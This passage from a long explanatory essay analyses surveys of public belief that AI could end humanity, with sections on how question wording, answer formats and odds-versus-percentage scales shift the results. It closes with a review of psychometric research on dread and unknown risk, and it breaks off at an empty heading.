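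| YouGov, 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 US adult citizens | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 18% very, 27% somewhat, 22% not very, 16% not at all concerned, 18% not sure |
| Fox News, 28 February–2 March 2026 | 1,004 registered voters | Concern that AI will "eventually take control of humans" | 52% extremely or very, 47% not very or not at all concerned |
| Yahoo/YouGov, 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% likely |
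| Axios/YouGov, 18–21 July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Whether AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race" | Three in four Democrats and Republicans agreed |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | 4,415 US adults | Whether AI "could threaten the future of civilization" | 61% agreed |

The results differ partly because the surveys asked different questions and offered different answers. In YouGov's survey, 18% said they were not sure, while Quinnipiac's published answers account for all but about 2% of respondents. Excluding those who were not sure, 54% of YouGov's respondents were concerned, which closes about a third of the gap with Quinnipiac.

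A country's support for pausing AI development is a poor guide to how many of its people believe AI could end humanity, although news reports often print the two figures side by side. Politico's poll found 48% in favour of a pause and 31% in favour of continued development. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, at least 15% must have seen that risk without favouring a pause. In April 2023, by contrast, YouGov found that 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, when fewer than half were concerned about the end of the human race.

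### YouGov's question since 2023

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth, and using the same question each time makes it possible to measure a trend. In the first survey, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned.

| | April 2023 | November 2023 | December 2024 | March 2025 | June 2025 | April 2026 |
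|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned | 46% | 43% | 36% | 37% | 43% | 45% |

The November 2023 figure comes from YouGov's survey of 1,989 adults. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports the low point, from a survey of 1,110 adults that ended in early December 2024. YouGov (2025) reports the rise the following year.

Some of these movements could be chance. YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.8 percentage points for its April 2026 survey of 1,099 people, so the margin for the difference between two surveys of this kind is 3.8 × √2, or 5.4 points. A simple random sample of the same size would have a margin of 3.0 points. YouGov's is larger because of weighting, which counts some people's answers more heavily than others' so that the sample matches the population. Weights that average 1 and have a standard deviation of s multiply the margin by about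 √(1 + s²). YouGov's had a standard deviation of 0.809, which gives a factor of 1.29 and raises the margin from 3.0 to about 3.8. The 5.4-point margin is only a rough guide, because YouGov's respondents come from a panel that people opt into.

By this measure, the ten-point fall between April 2023 and December 2024 was real. The six-point rise between March and June 2025 just exceeds the margin, if the March survey was of similar size, but the further two-point rise by April 2026 does not. The share who were very concerned hardly changed. It was 19% in April 2023, 18% that November, 16% in June 2025 and 18% in April 2026. There seems to be a fairly constant group of very worried people and a larger group whose milder concern comes and goes.

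Concern was almost the same at the end of the three years as at the start, although AI systems had become far more capable. If extinction sounds less absurd to people as AI improves, concern should have risen. The theory that people worry less as time passes without a catastrophe fits the decline up to 2024, but it doesn't explain why concern recovered in 2025, when AI had still caused no catastrophe.

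YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, found that 61% of liberals were concerned that AI could end humanity, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives slipped from 45% to 44%. These figures don't give the national share, which also depends on moderates, but that share would be above its 2023 level unless moderates had become much less concerned.

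### How many reject the idea outright

People who are concerned about an outcome, or see a substantial risk of it, can't consistently think it impossible. The share who express no concern, or see no substantial risk, is therefore the largest share who could consistently think so. That share is 37% in the Politico poll and 27% in the Quinnipiac poll. The Politico figure includes people who see a small risk and people who don't know.

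The answer "not at all concerned" comes closer to denying that AI could end humanity. Quinnipiac recorded it from 11% of adults and YouGov from 16% in April 2026. YouGov had earlier recorded it from 17% in April 2023 and 23% that November. Some of these people may accept that extinction is possible but expect it long after they die, or see no point in worrying about something they can't prevent. Some who chose "not very concerned" may think it impossible. As a rough estimate, between a tenth and a quarter of Americans dismiss the idea, so the prediction that most people would dismiss it has failed.

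One reason may be that the premise has become familiar. Thinking machines were among Yudkowsky's examples of things that sounded absurd in 2007. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 10% said AI was already more intelligent than people and another 44% said it was likely to become so eventually. Only 14% said this was "not likely at all". The Yahoo result suggests people don't hold such views firmly, but few treat the idea as nonsense.

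YouGov also, in effect, ran an accidental test of the absurdity heuristic. In March 2026 it asked about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, without naming AI. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% were concerned and 45% were not. "A technology" covers nuclear weapons and engineered diseases as well as AI, so concern about it should be at least as high as concern about AI alone. If AI made extinction sound like a fantasy, naming it should have lowered the figure sharply, but when YouGov asked about AI a few days later, 45% were concerned.

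The four-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the surveys asked different people. But if mentioning AI made the outcome much less believable, the surveys should have shown it. If the difference is real, it resembles Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people can judge an outcome more likely when it is described with a specific cause than when it is described alone.

The same April survey gives more support to a weaker version of the prediction, that people are readier to dismiss extinction than more ordinary harms. YouGov also asked about 15 other possible results of AI, such as deepfakes, job losses and harmful weapons. The share who said they were not at all concerned was 16% for the end of the human race and no more than 6% for each of the others. This could be because extinction seems absurd, but it could also be because people sensibly judge it less likely than deepfakes,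 which already exist.

The probability people assign is harder to determine, because words such as "moderate" and "significant" have no agreed numerical value. Two respondents who both put the risk at 5% might choose different words. If "likely" means more than 50%, though, the 53% in the Yahoo poll gave a probability more than five times the median AI researcher's estimate of 10% in the latest AI Impacts survey, which asked about a broader set of outcomes. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes another poll, in which 27% of registered voters thought human extinction from AI likely. This lower figure undermines the claim that a majority expects AI to destroy humanity, but more than a quarter of voters still rated the risk well above the typical expert's estimate.

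The 17% who chose "almost certain" in Politico's poll hold a still more extreme view, if they meant that destruction is almost certain. Few experts apart from Roman Yampolskiy would agree with them. It makes no sense to say that the lack of a precedent has led these people to underestimate the risk. The other respondents may have underestimated or overestimated it, but we can't tell which from the poll's answer categories.

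### Party, age and knowledge

BusinessWorld reports that in the May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70% of Donald Trump's voters agreed that AI could threaten humankind, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's. Evangelical Christians were also more likely than others to agree strongly, by 32% to 24%. Politico's September 2026 poll found the reverse political split, with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters seeing at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump's.

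The match is a coincidence, since the polls asked different questions and grouped people by their votes in different elections. The YouGov series, which kept the same wording, suggests that the reversal happened because liberals became more worried while conservatives' level of worry stayed the same.

The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down Politico's results by vote. The same share of Harris and Trump voters, 17%, called the destruction of humanity almost certain. Most of the gap between the two groups is in the next category, with 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters seeing a "significant" risk.

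Polls in 2026 differed on which party was more concerned. In a Fox News poll early that year, 58% of Republicans and 63% of very conservative voters were extremely or very concerned about AI taking control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters. When YouGov asked about "a technology" in the same month, 46% of Democrats were concerned, compared with 37% of Republicans. Conservatives may respond more strongly to the idea of being controlled and liberals to the idea of everyone dying, but the two pollsters also used different samples and answer scales.

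By September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI in general very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

People may be taking their lead from politicians. Trump had played down the danger, while Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. But if Trump's supporters were following him, concern among conservatives should have fallen, and it barely changed in YouGov's series. The absurdity heuristic also can't explain why concern changed among liberals but barely did among conservatives, since extinction is equally unprecedented for both groups.

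Age divided people more than politics did in 2023. In April, 62% of adults under 30 were concerned that AI could end the human race, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over. Older people may be more sceptical because they have lived through many feared disasters that never came. Younger people also have more years ahead in which a catastrophe could reach them, and they may see more material about AI online. We can't tell from the age difference alone which of these explanations is right.

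People who claimed to know more about AI worried more. In the December 2024 survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with only 36% of all adults. Learning about AI may make extinction seem less outlandish, or worry may prompt people to learn. Some may also overrate their knowledge.

People who have worked in technology seem to hold firmer opinions than the general public without being much more worried. On the question about "a technology", 43% of those who had ever worked in the industry were concerned, close to the national 41%, but 51% were unconcerned, compared with 45% nationally. Some business leaders also take the idea seriously. Reason cites a survey of 119 people at a Yale meeting of chief executives in June 2023, in which 42% said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. The group was too small and selective to represent executives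 in general.

### Britain

Britons similarly take the threat seriously in surveys, but tend not to think of it first. In 2023, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* reported a ten-point rise in the share of Britons who named AI among the top threats to human survival. It also found that 64% wanted the government to develop realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up 20 points from a year earlier and 37 points from 2016.

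About as many Britons wanted plans for AI as for meteorites (62%) or for extreme events such as volcanic eruptions and tsunamis (64%). More than 80% wanted plans for nuclear threats, for pandemics and for climate change. People could want a plan for AI without expecting extinction, since robots could threaten them in lesser ways. But people seldom ask their government to prepare for something they consider absurd.

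Far fewer Britons think first of the risk to humanity's survival when AI comes up. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that 18% did in autumn 2023, when Britain hosted a summit on AI safety. Half thought first of AI's effects on everyday life, such as jobs and society.

Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked British adults, without mentioning AI, to name the three most likely causes of human extinction over the coming century. About 9% named AI, nearly as many as the 10% who named natural disasters. A lack of remembered examples can't fully explain the low figure for AI, since everyone can recall natural disasters and hardly more people named those. The other 91% may still think AI could end humanity, because they could name only three causes and may have thought others more likely. Britons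 may also have become more likely to mention AI since 2024, as YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern in September 2026.

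## How firm are the beliefs that the polls record?

In September 2026, 73% of American adults told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In another American survey that year, 34% listed AI among three likely causes of human extinction. In 2023, only 4% picked it as the single most likely cause. All three figures can be accurate, because the questions were about different things. But some of the variation between polls suggests that many people had no settled opinion before a pollster asked them.

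### Concern and likelihood

Asking people how concerned they are that AI will end the human race mixes several questions. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that often polls the public on such risks, pointed out in April 2023 that respondents may be reporting how probable they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still sensibly answer "somewhat concerned", because it is about as bad as an outcome can get.

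Rethink Priorities therefore asked 2,444 American adults how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects of any kind. It estimated that 72% of the population worried little or not at all, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot. In YouGov's polls that month, 46% were concerned that AI might end humanity. If the samples are comparable, at least 18% of Americans had that concern but worried little or not at all about AI in daily life.

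Concern also differs from perceived likelihood. In a second survey that April, YouGov asked people how likely they thought nine possible causes of extinction were and how concerned they were about each. An act of God seemed likely to 62% of people but concerned only 42%, perhaps because some believers don't fear it. For AI the two figures were close, with 44% calling extinction likely and 46% expressing concern.

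YouGov's likelihood question set no time limit, so respondents could have had any period in mind. Rethink Priorities did set limits, and estimated that 22% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. The time limits probably explain much of the drop from YouGov's 44%, but the answer options also differed. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely", and some people who chose it might have told YouGov "somewhat likely".

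### Did an earlier question create the concern?

YouGov's first poll on extinction, earlier in April 2023, drew criticism for its question order. Just before asking about the end of the human race, YouGov had asked about a pause in AI development and quoted an open letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". That could have made respondents fearful.

In the second survey, of 1,000 adult citizens, YouGov moved the pause question to after the extinction questions. It first asked about the end of humanity from any cause, then asked how likely each of the nine causes was, with "impossible" as an option. Ten per cent chose "impossible" for AI, and YouGov asked only the others how concerned they were about it. Concern hardly changed, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, compared with 19% and 27% in the first poll.

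The level of concern therefore didn't depend on that one warning. The comparison can't rule out an effect of question order, because YouGov made several changes at once and didn't assign people to the two versions at random. Removing the warning may have lowered concern, but thinking about eight other ways humanity could end may have raised it.

Another result from the same survey shows that people's answers do depend on what a question brings to mind. Before YouGov named any cause, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons ending it. Nobody can consistently worry more about one cause of extinction than about extinction from all causes together. The 23-point gap for nuclear weapons is too large to be chance, though the three-point gap for AI could be. YouGov describes this as the conjunction fallacy, the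 same error made by the analysts whom Tversky and Kahneman asked about Poland.

Some people also seem ready to worry about almost anything on a list. A quarter of YouGov's respondents were concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and a tenth were concerned about all nine causes listed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports a similar tendency among forecasters. Tournament participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons. An answer about AI may partly reflect how dangerous a person thinks the world is in general.

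### Ranking AI against other threats

In YouGov's second survey, AI came fifth of the nine causes by concern:

| Possible cause of human extinction | Very or somewhat concerned, April 2023 |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

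By likelihood AI came only seventh, ahead of infertility and aliens.

Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction. About 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI, which came last of the five specific threats. The 4% is very weak evidence of how many people dismiss the risk from AI. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 11% from nuclear war and 10% from AI would choose nuclear war, and so might someone who thinks AI extinction is a fantasy.

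Both rankings date from a few weeks after the release of GPT-4, and Americans may order the threats differently now. More recently, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of extinction risks, has surveyed Americans on the subject. Its question doesn't mention AI and asks them to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The group counts the answers "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology".

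| | December 2022 | April 2023 | April 2024 | December 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed AI among three causes | 7% | 12% | 15% | 24% | 34% |

If the last two surveys each had 300 respondents, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 7 points, so the latest rise is probably more than chance. The 34% level is less reliable, and the Observatory doesn't consider it very meaningful in itself. The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and the Observatory admits that some didn't take every question seriously.

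The share of people who listed AI unprompted doubled between April 2023 and December 2025, while the share who told YouGov they were concerned about extinction from AI was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2023. This may be because people who take paid online surveys follow AI more closely than the public does. But both trends could also be accurate, since about the same number of people may have been willing to express concern when a pollster raised the subject, while more of them came to think of AI on their own.

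Prompting seems to matter in Britain too. About 9% of Britons named AI when Rethink Priorities asked an open question in 2024, whereas about 17% chose it from a list in a 2023 YouGov poll. The pattern was reversed for climate change, which 58% named unprompted and 38% chose from the list. Most respondents gave three answers to the open question, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked only about two from the list. That difference would lower every figure in the YouGov poll, but AI's was still higher there than in the open question.

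Rethink Priorities suggests that some people never think of AI as a cause of extinction but find it plausible once somebody mentions it. Others may think of it but keep quiet for fear of looking silly, until they see it on a list and realize that it is an acceptable answer. This second explanation would be a social form of the absurdity heuristic, in which people expect others to find the idea absurd.

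In its 2023 American survey, Rethink Priorities tried to detect self-censorship by asking people to guess what share of the population thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13% and the average was 18%, while 9% said they thought so themselves. People may have been attributing their own hidden views to others, or they may equally have misjudged what others think. The survey results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

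### What people mean by a small probability

Asking people for a number should avoid the vagueness of words like "likely" and "concerned". Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. According to Williams, most of them were from Britain and the United States. Their median estimate was 2%, between the superforecasters' estimate and the experts'.

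The institute then surveyed the same group again, this time showing them ten examples of known probabilities. For example, a coin lands tails 1 time in 2, lightning kills about 1 person in 300,000 over a lifetime, and a random newborn has about 1 chance in 10 million of becoming president of the United States. People now had to answer by filling in the missing number in "1 in X".

| Median estimate of human extinction by 2100 | From any cause | From AI |
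|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| Public, as a percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public, as odds, after seeing the examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for AI fell from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. In a world of eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270. A government that took these estimates literally would adopt very different policies depending on which form its pollster had used.

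Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses the result in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He thinks people often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, because few things they deal with day to day are that rare. He recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, once called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at perhaps 15%.

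The percentage scale may be part of the problem. Someone who thinks an event is possible but extremely unlikely has few natural answers between 0% and 1%, and 0% sounds like a denial. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%. Some people who answered 1% may have meant "almost none". But the median was about 15%, and people who chose numbers that high could easily have chosen 1%.

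The examples may have corrected people's estimates or merely anchored them. Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number a person has just seen, even an irrelevant one. When the institute removed the lowest examples and asked again, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have been anchored, but Karger notes that they may also have been trying to say that the risk was very low.

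An example can improve a guess, as Karger showed in the interview. His host, Luisa Rodriguez, thought the chance that an American would die of a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger gave the true figure as about 1 in 50,000. One person's guess proves little, though, and nobody can check a guess about extinction from AI against a known figure.

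The institute changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, so its test can't separate their effects. Readers of its announcement suggested giving one group rare examples and another common ones, with examples and answers in percentages for the first group and in odds for the second. If the rare examples alone caused the fall, only the first group should give very low estimates, and if the odds format alone caused it, only the second group should.

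Laboratory studies of decisions offer little help with probabilities as small as the public's lower estimate of extinction from AI. The "rare" event in the standard problem in *Sample decisions with description and experience* (2022) is six million times as likely. Karger says most evidence on good forecasting also comes from more likely events, with probabilities between 20% and 80%.

Experts' estimates may be vulnerable to the same effect. A member of the institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity, expected it to be weaker among experts who had already thought about the risk and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. When he was interviewed, Karger had not yet tested either group. Other changes in wording do affect experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported a range of answers to its three versions of the extinction question, which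 asked about AI advances in general, humans' inability to control advanced AI, and AI advances within the next 100 years.

The answer format may also affect the estimates. Kestin and Soares had their audience tick a range, whereas AI Impacts let researchers write any number. Kestin and Soares list this difference, along with self-selection and the two years between the surveys, among the possible reasons their audience's estimates were much higher. Comparing the public's probability with the experts' is therefore risky unless both groups answered in the same format.

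### Opinions made up on the spot

Political scientists have long known that people will answer questions they have no opinion on. In 1964 Philip Converse examined interviews in which the same Americans had answered the same questions three times between 1956 and 1960. On some issues their answers changed so much, and with so little pattern, that he thought a minority held firm views while the rest answered more or less at random. He later called such answers non-attitudes.

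John Zaller gave a less bleak explanation in 1992. He argued that most people have many considerations in mind, some of them conflicting, and answer from whichever come to mind first. Someone might remember a frightening headline about AI one week and a chatbot's silly mistake the next, and sincerely give two different answers. Christopher Achen had objected to Converse in 1975 that a vague question can also make a steady opinion look unstable. That objection applies strongly to wording such as "somewhat concerned" and "moderate risk".

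Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, may also distort survey answers. It could have inflated the 61% who agreed in a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll that AI could threaten civilisation. Pollsters can check for it by giving half the sample the opposite statement. If most people agree with that too, neither result is good evidence of what people believe. Demand effects arise when people guess what the researcher expects and answer accordingly.

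In its second survey, YouGov tested for demand effects, though with questions about a pause in AI development rather than extinction. It randomly gave people a plain question, one that quoted the open letter, or one that quoted both the letter and its critics. Support for a pause was 57% with the plain question, 61% with the letter, and 60% with the letter and its critics. YouGov concluded that wording made little difference. But with about 333 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between groups was more than 7 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

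The version that quoted only the letter used the same words as YouGov's first poll, but support was eight points below the 69% recorded just days earlier. By then the letter was no longer fresh news, and the question followed several others about extinction. Rethink Priorities found 51% support later that month, when it presented both sides and let people say they were neutral, which 20% did. A majority supported a pause every time, but many supporters seem to have held the view weakly.

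### How to recognise a held belief

YouGov's steady results don't show that individuals have steady beliefs, because the pollster doesn't try to question the same people each time. Suppose 46% of a sample express concern, and researchers ask the same people again a month later. The total will be about 46% again whether everyone has a fixed view or everyone answers at random with a 46% chance of expressing concern. But in the first case, everyone who expressed concern before will do so again, while in the second only about 46% of them will.

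If a share f of people hold fixed views, and concern is as common among them as among the rest, the proportion of concerned people who repeat their concern when asked again will be f + (1 − f) × 0.46. A result of 73% would mean that half the sample had a fixed view. This model is too simple, since some people change their minds for good reasons, but repeated interviews would at least put a limit on how much of the 46% is noise.

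The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the same people again, and their typical answer changed enormously. But the question had also changed, so the result shows how fragile their estimates were, not whether they would have answered the same question differently. A proper panel study would repeat the wording exactly, then vary the answer format at random in a later round.

Real beliefs should also fit with a person's other opinions. Rethink Priorities found that Americans who thought AI was more likely to cause extinction within 50 years also worried more about AI and were more likely to support a pause. Purely random answers would not produce this pattern, but a general dislike of AI could. The link with support for regulation was not robust, and worry was more closely related to expecting AI to cause net harm than to expecting extinction.

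If people hold these beliefs weakly, the polls could miss the discount that writers on catastrophic risk describe. Respondents give up nothing by expressing concern, and a person who privately thinks of AI extinction as a film plot may still say that it would be terrible. That person's actual belief might be closer to the odds of 1 in 30 million than to the 2%.

But respondents may have improvised both numbers, in which case the polls overstate a belief that hardly exists. The absurdity heuristic still wouldn't explain their answers, because it applies to people who have heard of the risk and discount it as unbelievable. These respondents would not have thought about the risk, and hearing about it might be enough to change their answers.

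If people judged extinction from AI by the absurdity heuristic, most would call it impossible or give it a probability close to zero. Only 10% chose "impossible" when YouGov offered it, so the first prediction still fails. The second is unresolved, because the public's typical estimate is far from zero when people answer in percentages and very close to zero when they answer in odds. Neither figure is a sound measure of what people believe until someone tests the two formats separately.

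## How does the psychometric study of risk measure dread and the unknown?

Psychologists study why people fear some dangers more than others using the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on many qualities and researchers look for the few dimensions behind the ratings. Its best-known results suggest that people fear a hazard more when it is catastrophic, uncontrollable and new. An AI catastrophe would be all three, so these results imply that the public should find it alarming, whereas the absurdity heuristic would lead people to dismiss it.

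### From ratings to dimensions

The method grew out of a dispute over which risks a society should accept. In 1969 Chauncey Starr tried to answer this from statistics on risks people already tolerated. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from a voluntary activity such as skiing as from an involuntary hazard such as food preservatives, if the benefits are equal. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein recount in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that doubts about Starr's assumptions led researchers to ask people directly instead.

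In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, including members' husbands, about 30 activities and technologies. Some participants judged the risk of dying from each one, and others judged its benefit to society. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item that seemed three times as risky got a 30. Everyone then rated all 30 items from 1 to 7 on nine qualities, such as how new the risk was and how much people could control it. The researchers averaged the answers to get nine ratings for each hazard.

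Factor analysis reduces such ratings to a few underlying dimensions, or factors. The hazards and ratings in this table are invented to show how it works:

| Invented hazard | Catastrophic | Dreaded | Uncontrollable | New | Unknown to science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental reactor | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Old dam | 6 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| New sweetener | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Bicycle | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

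The ratings for "catastrophic", "dreaded" and "uncontrollable" correlate with one another at between 0.6 and 0.89. "New" and "unknown to science" correlate with each other at 1, and neither correlates with the other three. The five columns therefore measure little more than two separate things.

The analysis first finds the weighted combination of columns, or factor, that captures the most variation. It then finds a second factor, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. A quality's loading is its correlation with a factor. The first factor has loadings of 1 for "catastrophic" and 0.89 each for "dreaded" and "uncontrollable". The squares of these loadings add up to 2.6, so with five columns the factor accounts for 2.6/5, or 52%, of the variation. The second factor has loadings of 1 for "new" and "unknown to science" and accounts for 2/5, or 40%. Two numbers per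 hazard therefore capture 92% of the variation in the original five.

Researchers name the factors after looking at the loadings, and a name such as "dread" can suggest more emotion than the ratings contain. The analysis also covers only the qualities researchers ask about, and it can't show that people would have thought of those qualities unprompted. Slovic and Lichtenstein's group had found that threats to future generations mattered in people's ratings, but when Earle and Lindell let people describe industrial hazards in their own words, nobody mentioned future generations.

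### What the early studies found

By the time Slovic reviewed the field in 1987, the two main dimensions had become standard. Dread combined lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences, a gut feeling of dread, and an unfair division of risks and benefits. Unknown risk combined newness, delayed harm, effects that people can't observe, and ignorance of the danger among both scientists and the people exposed to it.

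Nuclear power stood out in the 1978 study because it scored very high on both dread and the unknown. In a later and larger set of hazards, DNA technology and radioactive waste were also high on both dimensions, while bicycles, power mowers and cars were low on both. People saw microwave ovens and antibiotics as unknown but not dreadful. They dreaded nerve gas and large dams but thought those risks were well understood.

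Dread was the best predictor of how risky people thought a hazard was. The more dread a hazard evoked, the more people wanted its risks reduced and the stricter the regulation they favoured. Slovic and colleagues report that, among 95 members of the public who rated the original 30 hazards, average perceived risk had a correlation of 0.71 with how likely an accident was to be fatal, 0.68 with dread and 0.30 with catastrophic potential. Its correlation with familiarity was only 0.05, so in these data a hazard's newness by itself barely predicted how risky people thought it was.

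Experts ranked nuclear power twentieth in risk among the 30 items, while League members and students both ranked it first and members of a business club ranked it eighth. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year, but the public's didn't, even though people's estimates of yearly deaths were fairly similar to the technical estimates. Many people therefore feared nuclear power more than its record of deaths warranted. They were partly responding to the possibility of a disaster that hadn't happened, which is close to the reverse of the no-precedent discount.

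Newness and ignorance matter more when something goes wrong. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, yet it led to stricter regulation and higher costs for reactors around the world. Slovic and colleagues thought people had taken it as a sign that nobody understood the technology well enough to control it. To test this, they asked 78 students to imagine, for each of 30 hazards, an accident that killed one or two people, and to rate how far it would serve as a warning of similar or worse accidents. The ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with dread and 0.71 with unknown risk. Squaring these figures shows that dread accounts for 34% of the variation in the ratings and unknown risk for 50%.

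### The same study in 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The participants ranked the risk of the 30 hazards in much the same order as in 1978 (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.83). Two factors again captured most of the variation in the nine qualities (84%, compared with 80% in 1978), but the make-up of the factors had changed. In the table, a positive loading means that hazards high on the factor tend to have the quality.

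| Quality of the hazard | Unknown, 1978 | Unknown, 2013 | Dread, 1978 | Dread, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.39 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | 0.85 | −0.28 | −0.10 |
| New | 0.87 | 0.88 | −0.14 | 0.31 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | 0.83 | −0.45 | −0.18 |
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
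| Catastrophic | 0.62 | −0.18 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Fatal | 0.11 | −0.70 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Share of variation | 59% | 47% | 21% | 37% |

The familiar division into dread and the unknown is much clearer in the 2013 results than in those from 1978. In 1978, dread, catastrophe and lack of control all loaded more heavily on the factor that researchers now call "unknown" than on the other factor, which mostly reflected whether accidents were fatal. Fischhoff and his co-authors named the two factors "technological risk" and "severity".

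Nuclear power had dropped to tenth of the 30 hazards on unknown risk. It remained the most dreaded, with an average dread rating of 5.3 out of 7, compared with 1.6 for bicycles. But hazards don't always seem better understood with time. Vaccines, like school and college football, moved up on both unknown risk and dread. Both studies had so few participants that these shifts are only rough indications.

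People had also become more accepting. In 26% of their judgements, they said that a hazard should be safer, down from 50% in 1978. Perceived risk and the wish to reduce it had correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the original study's two groups, but only 0.19 and 0.25 in the later study, too weak to distinguish from chance. Handguns ranked highest for perceived risk, yet the average answer was that their risk was about right. That average, a geometric mean, may hide disagreement. If one person wants handguns to be ten times safer and another would accept ten times the risk, their answers average to exactly "acceptable".

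The most awkward result for the usual account concerns the unknown. Fox-Glassman and Weber fitted an equation to the 30 hazards' average scores:

perceived risk = 35.3 + 4.4 × dread − 4.5 × unknown

Each extra point on the unknown dimension therefore lowered a hazard's perceived risk by about as much as an extra point of dread raised it. When the researchers entered all nine qualities as separate predictors, perceived risk rose by 14.4 points for each step towards newness on the seven-point scale. It also rose by 17.3 points for each step towards the danger being known precisely to those exposed. The unknown dimension therefore combines newness, which raised perceived risk, with a lack of knowledge among those exposed, which lowered it. New hazards are usually also poorly known, so 30 hazards are too few to separate the two effects reliably. The choice of hazards may partly explain why less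 known ones seemed less risky, since many of the least understood, such as food colouring and preservatives, are rather mild.

### The affect heuristic

Slovic and others later proposed the affect heuristic as a mechanism behind such ratings: people judge a thing's risks and benefits by whether it gives them a good or bad feeling. People who like a technology tend to think it useful and safe, and those who dislike it tend to think the opposite. Perceived benefit therefore falls as perceived risk rises. Actual risk and benefit often rise together, because people have little reason to keep a dangerous technology that does them no good.

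In experiments that Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues published in 2000, people who read that a technology had large benefits judged it less risky, although the text contained nothing about its risks. The inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was also stronger when people had to answer quickly, as one would expect if they were relying on a feeling.

Neither the 1978 study nor the replication found much relation between risk and benefit across the 30 hazards. But both studies had separate groups judge risks and benefits, and told each group to ignore the other factor. That design would make it hard to detect a feeling that influences both of one person's judgements. Such a feeling may also affect some people more than others. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1983 analysis of individuals by Tiemann and Tiemann, which found a "polarized" type who saw beneficial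 activities as safe and vice versa, and another type who saw some activities as both risky and highly beneficial.

### The critics and the reply

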